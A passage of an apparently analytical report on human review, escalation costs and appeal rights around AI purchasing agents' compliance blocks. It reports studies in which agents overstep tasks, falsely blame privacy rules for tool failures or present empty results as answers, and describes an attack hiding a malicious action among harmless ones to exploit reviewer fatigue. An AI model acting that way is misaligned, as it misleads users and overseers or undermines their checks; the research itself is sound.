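PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that in another survey, every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not carry out actions. Confidence may also be falling where agents do act. In Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026), the share of firms that let agents change live software after automated tests alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A drop that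 large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

Executives also complain about their controls. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that 75% of 1,667 senior executives had seen governance, risk or compliance delay an AI-driven action. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that 87% of 3,600 decision-makers in a separate survey saw a gap in approval and control. These surveys record what managers want and dislike, but don't measure whether human approval prevents more harm than it causes.

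### When reviewers run short of time

If reviewers can't check every case, they should check those where a review saves the most. The saving is the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*B*, minus *r*. In the example, reviewing a flagged order saves about $3,400 and reviewing an unflagged one saves about $1,000. A team with time for 500 reviews should take all 288 flagged orders and 212 unflagged ones.

Human review reduces expected harm the most exactly at the threshold between allowing and blocking, where either choice would do equal expected harm. Sorting the review queue by risk alone would therefore be a mistake, because a near-certain violation hardly needs a review.

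Scarcity also raises the cost of a review. Time spent on one order can't be spent on another, so *r* should include the saving lost on the most valuable case left unreviewed. If that raises *r* from $30 to $1,030, the range for escalation shrinks from 0.003–99.4% to about 0.1–79%.

Another drawback of sending cases to a person is the wait. Suppose a reviewer can handle four cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the simplest queue model gives an average time to a decision of half an hour when two cases arrive per hour, two and a half hours at 3.6 cases, and five hours at 3.8. If 40 cases arrive each day and the reviewer can clear only 32, the backlog reaches 160 cases after 20 working days, and a new case waits five days.

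Let *D* be the harm from delaying a permitted action. Escalation costs *r* + (1 − *p*)*D*. If the order misses its deadline, *D* is as large as *B*, and escalation costs more than a block because the firm has also paid for the review. The three-way rule therefore works only when a decision will arrive in time. Slow checks already delay or stop legitimate payments, according to PYMNTS's *Fast Money Needs Faster Fraud Checks*.

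### What happens when reviewers get tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* combines limited attention with the choice of a threshold. Its test set consists of 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. The author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard gave each action a risk score and then either allowed or escalated it, with no option to block. The study assigned these costs:

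| Correct label | Cost of allowing | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly all the safe ones. A stronger scoring model could safely allow only a few more actions. The result depends on the ratio of 50 to 1 and on a penalty of only 1 for a needless escalation. That penalty may suit a programmer who has to click a button, but it is far too low for a factory that stands idle while it waits.

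Reviewers may also disagree about the right answer. In the same study, a language model labelled the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Agreement between the roles was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. If human reviewers differ this much, the outcome of a supplier's order could depend on who is on duty. But one model imitated all three reviewers, so the result may exaggerate or understate real disagreement.

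For fatigue, the study assumes that a reviewer makes no mistakes in the first *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. After *n* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

When *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Each case the guard escalates gives the reviewer a chance to catch a dangerous action but makes later reviews less reliable.

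| Reviews before fatigue starts (*C*) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, escalating about two-thirds of the actions is safer than escalating all of them. This result follows from an assumed fatigue curve that was not fitted to real people. The model's reviewers never recover from fatigue, so a firm could do better by giving its reviewers breaks or sharing the work. The high failure rates come partly from a weak guard and a hard test set. Tired reviewers in the model only let dangerous actions through, whereas real ones might start refusing anything unfamiliar, which would add wrongful blocks.

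An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with *C* at 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% stopped every attack until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the lower rate no longer helped. A criminal could try this on a factory by sending dozens of ordinary invoices before the fraudulent one.

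### How well people judge an agent's actions

Even fresh reviewers make many mistakes. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent actions each. Procurement was one of three subject areas. Half of the actions were violations, some of which were visible only from earlier steps. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send that auditor a file. The request looked fine, but the agent had built the file from the raw invoices.

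Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Permitted actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

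Reviewers shown better evidence approved violations less than half as often, but they also refused more permitted actions. The difference between the last two displays is uncertain, with only 20 people per display. The study suggests that a case sent to a person can still be wrongly blocked, since even the group that refused least turned down one permitted action in 12.

These errors change the three-way rule. If a reviewer approves a share *m* of violations and refuses a share *f* of permitted actions, escalation costs

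*r* + *mpL* + *f*(1 − *p*)*B*,

leaving out delay. For the stopped packing line, with *L* at $1 million, *B* at $50,000 and *r* at $30, the range in which escalation is cheapest shrinks dramatically:

| Reviewer | Escalate when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.003% and 99.94% |
| As accurate as the volunteers with the best display | 0.9% and 15% |
| As accurate as the volunteers with the short description | 0.9% and 7.7% |

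At *p* = 1%, a reviewer with the short description barely helps, since escalating the order costs about $9,700 on average and allowing it costs $10,000. At 5%, close to the two-way threshold, the same reviewer cuts the cost from $47,500 to about $31,500, or to about $18,800 with the best display. So the advice to escalate almost everything depended heavily on assuming a perfect reviewer. Real staff may know their suppliers better than volunteers do, but they may also get used to approving orders if only one case in 100 is a violation.

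A firm might try to save its reviewers' time by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved every action separately. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. The third group wrote standing rules for four categories, including spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

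The 35 people in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They tended to approve these requests: of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. This group blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the first group, who reviewed each action, and 54% for the second, who had help from the model. Only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably reduce total time once the time spent writing them was included.

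Not all 133 approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but users are entitled to accept extra help. When the agent asked 31 people in the third group about phoning the airport, all of them agreed. A purchasing manager has less freedom, because approving a payment doesn't make it legal. People with standing rules may have approved more because they felt that the rules already protected them, but the study didn't test this. Its clearest lesson for a firm is that "ask" only postpones a decision, so the firm still needs someone with the time and information to make it.

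Outside the laboratory, people often stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. Some users faced hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A firm that relaxes its checks because staff approve 99% of cases could therefore be relying on approvals given without thought.

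### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can become wrong before the agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. The system described in the paper records the facts behind each approval and checks the case again if any of them change.

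A replay of 42 scripted cases, containing 43 proposed actions, compared a system that rechecks actions with one that checks each action only once. Rechecking raised escalations from 5 to 14. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect with a single check and only one with rechecking. In that case, the facts changed after the action had left the system, which then had to compensate for the effect. Rechecking also held one of the 15 harmless cases unnecessarily, because an amount had changed but was still within the limit.

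Nine extra escalations for 14 fewer harmful actions is an excellent tradeoff, but the comparison was easy to win because Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and the other system could not recheck anything. A simpler system that checked the current amount just before payment would also have caught the claim. The replay also did not measure how long people took to answer.

Which changes trigger a recheck also affects the workload. In a further test with many irrelevant changes, a version that reacted to any change needlessly repeated 74 checks and withdrew five approvals, while the version that tracked only relevant facts did neither. Rechecking could make a long queue longer, because the longer an approved order waits, the more likely a relevant fact is to change and send it back to the reviewer.

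### Replacing a failed supplier

Delay is especially hard to judge when a supplier has already failed. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) gave purchasing agents for a supermarket chain rules to consult before each action. Orders above $10,000 need human approval, and agents may contact only suppliers on a verified list. During a supply disruption, a person must also review every replacement of a supplier, whatever the value of the order.

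In one scenario, a supplier fails and the agent proposes to replace it with another from the verified list. The agent escalated the decision in all ten runs, which the researchers counted as correct because the rule required it. The added delay they report, 0.6 seconds, includes only the model's extra processing time. They didn't measure how long the manager took to reply or whether the shelves emptied in the meantime.

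The best argument for the rule is that a desperate buyer is easier to cheat or overcharge during a disruption. The replacement may also be short of stock, and a hurried contract could commit the chain to high prices for months. A manager may know about these problems when the agent doesn't. But the chain has already vetted the replacement, so the review may add little, and rival buyers may take the remaining stock while the order waits. A large disruption could also leave managers with dozens of replacements to review at once, just when they are busiest.

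Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the replacement is a bad choice, which would cost $20,000. Allowing it then costs $100 on average. A review costs $30, so it is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than about $70. If the missing goods cost the chain $2,000 a day in lost sales, the delay reaches that limit after about 50 minutes. A review is therefore worthwhile if the manager answers in ten minutes, but a wait from Saturday night until Monday would cost far more than the $100 average cost of allowing the replacement.

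A long contract worth $1 million could justify a much longer wait, so "regardless of order value" is the weakest part of the rule. The chain could instead approve replacements before any supplier fails, then let the agent buy a few days' stock immediately and leave the larger contract for the manager. The rules as written might not allow this, because another rule requires human confirmation for every irreversible purchase order or commitment to a supplier. On a strict reading, the replacement would have needed a manager's approval even without a disruption.

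### Responses short of a block

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a layer that allows, blocks or escalates an action depending on how easily someone can undo it and how much damage it could do. Bhadane and colleagues also use reversibility, but their system has more responses to choose from. If some doubt remains, it may let a reversible action proceed under observation, but it sends an irreversible one to a reviewer. If a document is missing, the system asks for it whether or not the action is reversible.

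Several responses could replace or shorten a human review:

| Response | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed hold that ends in release | Reversible actions, such as an order the firm can cancel | An attacker can act when nobody is watching |
| Timed hold that ends in refusal | Irreversible actions that can wait, such as a transfer due next week | Becomes a hard block if nobody answers |
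| Small trial order | Doubts about quality or fraud, even if payment is irreversible | A small payment can still break sanctions law |
| Request for documents | Irreversible actions with time to spare | The supplier may be slow, or the documents forged |
| Second model's check | Large numbers of reversible, low-value actions | May share the first check's mistakes |
| Weaker fallback | Irreversible actions that the agent can prepare but not complete | Someone still has to finish the job |

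A timed hold needs a default in case nobody responds. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, though the study didn't test this. The default should be release or refusal, whichever the two-way threshold favours, subject to the legal ceiling. Reversibility is only a guide to that choice. An oxygen order from a vetted supplier may deserve release by default even if the hospital can't get a refund, because running out would be much worse than losing the money.

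A trial order reduces *L* without changing *p*. If a new seller might be a fraud, buying one $40 valve instead of 200 cuts the possible loss from $8,000 to $40, and one valve is enough to restart the packing line. But a fraudulent seller may deliver the first valve and then steal the money for the next 199, so one good delivery shouldn't clear the seller for large orders.

Documents change *p* instead. A registration number that the layer can look up in an official register is stronger evidence than a certificate the supplier could have made itself. Asking for documents also gives an innocent supplier a chance to clear up a mistake before it loses the sale.

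A second model can answer in seconds, as in the two-step name check described earlier. Yan's experiment gives modest support for using one to decide which cases a person should see. The model allowed eight of the 18 actions, so people made 44% fewer decisions. It referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. But 18 scripted actions are too few to establish an error rate.

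A weaker fallback lets work continue with less power to do harm. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. For a purchasing agent, a compliance layer could remove the power to pay but still let the agent compare suppliers and draft the order. A person would only have to check the draft and send it. This saves time during office hours but does little for an urgent order at night.

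### Who answers out of hours

A firm whose agents buy at night and at weekends needs someone available at those times who has the authority to decide borderline cases. Bhadane and colleagues describe a junior underwriter who approves insurance for property worth $8.2 million. The approval is invalid because the rules require a senior colleague to give it. A factory could avoid invalid approvals by authorizing the night supervisor to release urgent orders of up to $1,000 from new suppliers, while leaving exact sanctions matches to a compliance officer.

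The person's decision must also determine whether the agent can act. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, contrasts an effective gate with an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent remains able to act. Failing to carry out an approval is just as harmful to a supplier. If the supervisor approves the valve but the layer doesn't release it until the compliance office opens, the order still stays blocked overnight.

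One person on call may not be enough. If each of two people answers within 15 minutes 90% of the time, and their absences are independent, at least one will answer 99% of the time. But a second person helps little if the sanctions server fails and every order arrives on the same phone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of using many agents. The layer should put the orders with the nearest deadlines and the largest losses first, and apply set defaults to the rest.

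In the earlier oxygen example, the hospital has from 11 a.m. to noon on Sunday to release the order. The layer could call the duty manager at once and a deputy after 15 minutes. If neither has answered by 11:30, it could release one day's supply from the vetted supplier, provided the match is only a similar name, and hold the rest for Monday.

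## Notice, reasons and appeal for those who are blocked

A reviewer at the factory can clear a mistaken name match before the valve supplier loses an order. If no reviewer sees the match, the supplier is best placed to correct it, because it can prove its identity and will keep losing orders until the mistake is fixed. Laws in Europe and the United States give several groups some right to reasons or an appeal, but almost none of these laws cover a company refused by another company's agent.

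### The parts of recourse

Full recourse has seven parts, and the valve supplier may get none of them.

| Part | What the supplier would need | What happens after a hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that the layer refused an order | The agent never sends the order, so the supplier hears nothing |
| True and specific reasons | The list entry that its name resembles | At most, the factory's log records the rule |
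| A way to submit evidence | An address for its registration number | It could write to the factory, if it knew why |
| An independent decision | A reviewer who did not write the rule | The same software judges the next order |
| A deadline | An answer before the next order | No clock starts |
| A remedy | The order, or a fair chance at the next one | A rival has the sale |
| Correction of the list or rule | A record that the two firms are different | The match stays and blocks the next order too |

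Blocked parties cannot ask for reasons or appeal unless they know they were blocked. A person whose post is removed from a social network can see that it is gone, but a supplier blocked by a compliance layer sees only a visit to its web shop that ended without a sale. The supplier has no account with the compliance layer and no contract with the company that sells the layer.

The reasons have to be specific enough for the blocked party to answer. A supplier declined "for compliance reasons" can only protest, but if the factory names the list entry, the supplier can show that its registration number differs from the listed firm's.

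Correcting the record is a separate step from the remedy. If the factory releases one order by hand but leaves the match in place, the next order will fail in the same way. If the error is in a database that many buyers share, a correction made only at the factory leaves the supplier blocked by the other buyers.

Lawyers would recognise much of this list as due process. Gordon (2025), in *Legality, Legitimacy, and Accountability*, summarises a chapter in which Erich Ferrari describes due process as clear law, notice of the accusation, access to the evidence and a chance to respond. In another chapter, Nicholas Turner argues that governments in effect outsource sanctions to private firms, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for the damage. The factory could easily refer the valve supplier to the software vendor, and the vendor could refer it to the sanctions office, which would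 correctly reply that the supplier is not on the list.

### When the stated reason is false

A supplier that does ask the factory may get a wrong answer from the agent. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested how agents explain a failure when a tool breaks without reporting an error. The agents had 12 business tools, including ones for looking up vendor records and checking stock. Singh made each tool return an empty list, a blank field, an unfamiliar error code or a fragment of a record, then gave four models 30 routine requests. Nothing in the instructions or tool descriptions prohibited any of the lookups.

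Under neutral instructions, an agent invented a restriction in one of 396 usable runs. When Singh added standard safety wording telling agents to prioritise privacy and security and not to share restricted or confidential information, they did so in 15 of 380 runs, about 4%. In one run, the agent said it could not provide a contract's termination clause because of "privacy and data security concerns", when in fact the tool had failed.

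Some of these answers are arguably defensible, since the added wording did forbid sharing confidential information and a medical record sounds confidential. Singh replies that the agents were still guessing, because nothing in the system marked any record as restricted. The 4% is an average over very different topics. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records, which came up in at most 32 runs, so the rate there was more than a quarter. None of the 15 involved the tools for vendor records or stock levels, which are the closest to purchasing. The test used only 30 distinct requests and fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

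A more common error, made in 56.6% of the neutral runs, was to treat the empty result as a real answer. If the supplier's catalogue were offline, an agent making this error might tell the factory that the supplier doesn't sell the valve. Singh counted "there is no profile data available" as a fabrication and "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest, a difference many users would hardly notice.

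Nobody blocked the agents in this experiment, so it doesn't show how they explain a real refusal. The results are still a good reason to take the explanation from the layer's log instead of the model. Singh proposes a simple check that looks for words such as "privacy" or "not authorized" in replies that follow an empty result. The check raised no false alarms in the neutral runs, but it missed the one invented restriction because that agent had blamed the limits of its functions rather than a policy.

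### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The largest test of recourse against automated decisions is the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms of all kinds since February 2024. It covers what platforms do to their users' posts, listings and accounts, but not purchases by AI agents.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes content or suspends an account must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the day the restriction starts. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term of service applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. Platforms don't have to provide a statement for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, such as spam.

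Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which can't be fully automated. Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, and that body normally has 90 days to decide. Small platforms are exempt from both duties. The researcher Paddy Leerssen, interviewed by Tech Policy Press (2025), stresses that the outside bodies are independent of the platforms but that their decisions are only advisory.

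In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users contested 165 million content moderation decisions directly with the platforms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, and most of those restrictions would probably have stood if nobody had complained.

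The European Commission also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms instead of removing content that someone had reported as illegal. A purchasing agent's compliance layer may likewise enforce many rules that the firm wrote itself. An appeal that considers only what the law requires would therefore do little for a supplier blocked by such a rule, for example a ban on every firm from one country.

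The statements of reasons are less informative than Article 17 suggests. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses 630 million statements that eight social networks sent to a public EU database in the second half of 2025. It cites earlier studies which found that platforms mostly referred to their terms of service without naming the specific provision. Some of those studies also found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in other documents but described the same kind of decision in the database as only partly automated, so a reader can't tell whether a machine decided the case.

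The common template described in the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) now makes it easier to compare the two sets of records. But Trujillo and colleagues found that all eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. X typically took about a month to send a statement to the database, and TikTok about two and a half weeks. These delays don't show when users received their reasons.

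A specific reason should be easier to give for a compliance block than for a moderation decision, because a name check already has the list entry and the score that caused the refusal, while a moderator has to judge whether a joke is hateful. The Act's procedure is difficult for the factory to apply because it starts with a user whom the platform can contact, and the factory's compliance layer has no such relationship with the supplier.

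### A year of decisions by an outside body

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified outside bodies. It handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and users pay nothing to submit one. Tech Policy Press notes that it started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. In the year to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of which were eligible, and made over 10,200 decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) divides them as follows:

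| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default ruling for the user, mostly because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after the Centre reviewed the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after the Centre reviewed the content | 1,193 | 12% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Among these, it overturned 52% of removals and 65% of removals under rules on restricted goods and services, the category closest to trade.

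Account suspensions show how a right to appeal can fail even when someone uses it. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but the Centre decided fewer than 150 of them by reviewing the content. It asks the platform for the last post that broke the rules. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and others sent only the user's profile text, which is of little use. If nothing suitable arrives within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default. Such a ruling is a formal win that may not help the user in practice, and the Centre hears every week from users frustrated with the process.

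The same thing could happen to a supplier. An outside reviewer can't judge a refusal without the order, the version of the list in force that day and the score. If a factory's log recorded only "denied", the reviewer would have nothing to examine. Any right of appeal against a compliance layer would therefore need a duty to keep these records and hand them over, and a consequence for failing to do so, such as automatically lifting the block where the law allows it.

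Decisions took 65 days on average. That may be bearable for a photographer in Czechia who complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude and saw it restored in March 2026. For the valve supplier, it would be far too late to win back the order, because the packing line needed its part within hours. The supplier can realistically hope for a fair chance at future orders, so correcting the record would help it more than a ruling on the lost sale. In a case from Romania, the Centre recommended that TikTok restore a post and remove the "strike" from the user's account, and TikTok did both. The factory could similarly clear the supplier's name in the matching software.

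Platforms must engage in good faith but don't have to follow the Centre's decisions. The Centre still lacks consistent data on how often they comply. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints by three civil society organisations about harmful content, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The Centre also complains that platforms do too little to tell users about outside bodies. In 2025, users took far fewer cases to these bodies than to the platforms themselves, and poor notice is probably one reason.

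### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate under the Digital Services Act depends on which cases are counted. Within the platforms, 30% of complaints succeeded. Outside bodies reversed the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. For Appeals Centre Europe, the rate was 59% in disputes where it reviewed the content and 88% when its default rulings were included. None of these figures measures the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong.

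The default rulings are the easiest to discount, because they record that a platform failed to send something and are no evidence about whether its original decision was right. An early figure from the Centre, which Tech Policy Press reported as more than three-quarters of decisions overturned, combined default rulings with real reversals.

A harder problem is that the people who appeal are not typical. Suppose a share *e* of a firm's blocks are wrongful, a share *u* of the wrongly blocked parties appeal, and a share *v* of the rightly blocked ones do. If the reviewer is always right, then

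reversal rate = *eu* / (*eu* + (1 − *e*)*v*).

Two invented firms show how misleading the result can be.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful blocks | 1,000 (10%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Wrongly blocked parties who appeal | 200 | 50 |
| Rightly blocked parties who appeal | 180 | 150 |
| Reversal rate | 53% | 25% |

Firm B makes five times as many mistakes as firm A, but its reversal rate is less than half of firm A's. This is because firm A tells suppliers when it blocks them, so many innocent ones appeal. Firm B doesn't, so most of its appeals come from sanctioned firms that already expect to be blocked. A manager who compared the two by reversal rate would end up rewarding firm B for not notifying its suppliers.

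If reviewers overturn only real mistakes, the reversals show that Firm A wrongly blocked at least 200 parties, or 2% of the total. But reviewers also make mistakes, and a reversal can rest on evidence that wasn't available at the first check, as when customs released some shipments after the importer produced records. To estimate its error rate, a firm would have to review a random sample of all its blocks, including uncontested ones.

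The Centre's own figures show that outcomes depend heavily on who complains. It overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the reviewed disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group that reports hate speech, and in 64% of those from a Polish group, "Never Again". It also overturned the platform's decision in all of the first 20 cases it reviewed about racist comments after a football match. These rates partly reflect how well campaigners choose their cases.

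The Centre also reviews complaints about content that platforms left up. It overturned 63% of those decisions, compared with 52% of removals, so the figures don't support a claim that platforms remove too much overall. The results differ by subject. For hate speech, the Centre overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave content up. For restricted goods, it overturned 65 of 100 removals and none of 19 decisions to leave content up. The restricted goods results look like excessive blocking, though the samples are small and not random.

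Only blocked suppliers would appeal, since a supplier that was wrongly approved has no reason to complain. If the factory loosened its rules after each successful appeal, its checks could gradually become too lenient.

### Who has a legal right today

Individuals have the broadest rights. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Other articles let people see the data a firm holds about them and have errors corrected.

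The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another firm relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might cover a vendor whose match score determines whether buyers will deal with a sole trader. In 2025, in a case about a phone company that refused a customer a contract, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied.

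These rights belong to human beings. If the valve supplier is one person trading under her own name, she could use them, though losing a $40 order is unlikely to count as a significant effect. A limited company can't use them, although its director might if the mistaken match concerns the director's name. The EU's AI Act also requires some users of high-risk AI systems to tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* describes a deal in May 2026 to set fixed dates for that duty. The duty also protects human beings rather than companies, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include vetting suppliers.

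In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would revise several digital laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR. The digital-rights network EDRi thought the revision would weaken one of the main safeguards against harmful automated decisions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text from the member states that seemed to drop the revision, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* makes the same point. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, lists no changes to Article 22 among those planned for the GDPR.

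The same list includes new criteria for when a firm may treat a person's request as excessive. In June the member states were still discussing whether "reasonable grounds" to believe a request was excessive or abusive should be enough to refuse it. These criteria matter because a request for one's own data is often the only way to discover a false match.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also has a position. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in the Parliament have paused because of a dispute within its largest group. For now, the existing text of the GDPR still applies.

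The EU's 2019 platform-to-business (P2B) Regulation protects firms that reach consumers through online marketplaces and similar services. Article 4 requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts or suspends a seller, and normally to give 30 days' notice before it ends the service altogether. Article 11 requires platforms, except small ones, to provide a free internal complaints system.

The Omnibus would repeal the regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's text would, however, keep Articles 4 and 11 in force until the end of 2032. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from the member states, would amend the regulation instead of repealing it and would also keep those two articles. But it would delete the articles on mediation, so a seller who lost an internal complaint would have one fewer option.

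The regulation covers only services that connect businesses with consumers, so it doesn't cover a marketplace where factories buy valves from other firms. The Digital Services Act could still help if such a marketplace removed the supplier's listing, but the Act doesn't apply when the listing stays up and a buyer's agent declines to use it.

Drivers, couriers and others who find work through an app have some of the most complete legal rights. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is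 hardly any experience of it yet.

Uber drivers have also used GDPR data requests to defend their rights, according to *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026). Turki also cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Omnibus would weaken employees' data protection.

A person or firm on an OFAC sanctions list can ask OFAC to be removed. Ferrari's chapter, as Gordon summarises it, argues that listed parties face severe restrictions with few legal protections and little accountability. In the EU, a listed party receives a statement of reasons and can ask the General Court to annul the listing.

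**Parties mistaken for someone on a list.** A sanctioned firm can apply for removal from the list, but the innocent valve supplier mistaken for it can't, because it was never listed. OFAC has a procedure for people whose money a bank has frozen because of mistaken identity. That procedure doesn't help the supplier when a purchasing agent declines to order, because no money has been frozen.

American consumers have more useful rights under the law that Sergio Ramirez invoked against TransUnion. A business that turns a consumer away because of a credit report must tell them so and name the company that supplied the report. The consumer can then dispute an error and send evidence to the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate. Correcting the error at the bureau would also help other businesses that use the same data. The law does not give companies these rights.

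### A company refused by another company's agent

A private firm can usually choose its suppliers without explaining itself. The best exception for the valve supplier is an existing contract, which a new supplier would not have. If the factory has promised to buy 500 valves a year and its compliance layer starts refusing them because of a name match, the supplier can sue for breach, and the factory would have to justify the refusal.

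Public buyers have stricter duties. Under EU procurement law, a losing bidder can ask for reasons and must get them within 15 days, but these rules apply only to contracts above certain values, so they don't cover a small purchase such as a valve. Competition law may help if a dominant buyer shuts out a supplier or if several buyers agree to boycott one, but buying the same software is much less clearly an agreement.

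The supplier might also sue a data vendor for defamation if the vendor told buyers that the supplier was under sanctions. But the vendor could answer that it reported only a possible match. And if the factory's own software made the match, no false statement has reached a third party.

EU sanctions law adds another obstacle. The 2014 regulation on people and firms linked to the conflict in Ukraine, like others of its kind, protects anyone who withholds funds in the good-faith belief that the regulation requires it, unless the refusal resulted from negligence. A supplier could argue that blocking on a name alone is negligent when a registration number was on the same web page. But it would first have to discover the block and then pay for a lawsuit, which few firms would do over a valve.

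In practice, the supplier mostly has to help itself. It can search for its name with OFAC's free tool and, if a listed firm appears, publish its own registration number and ownership where an agent can read them. It can also write to large customers before they order. These steps are cheap and worth taking, but they work only if the buyer's layer uses the extra information, which the supplier can't check from outside.

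### How much the factory should tell the supplier

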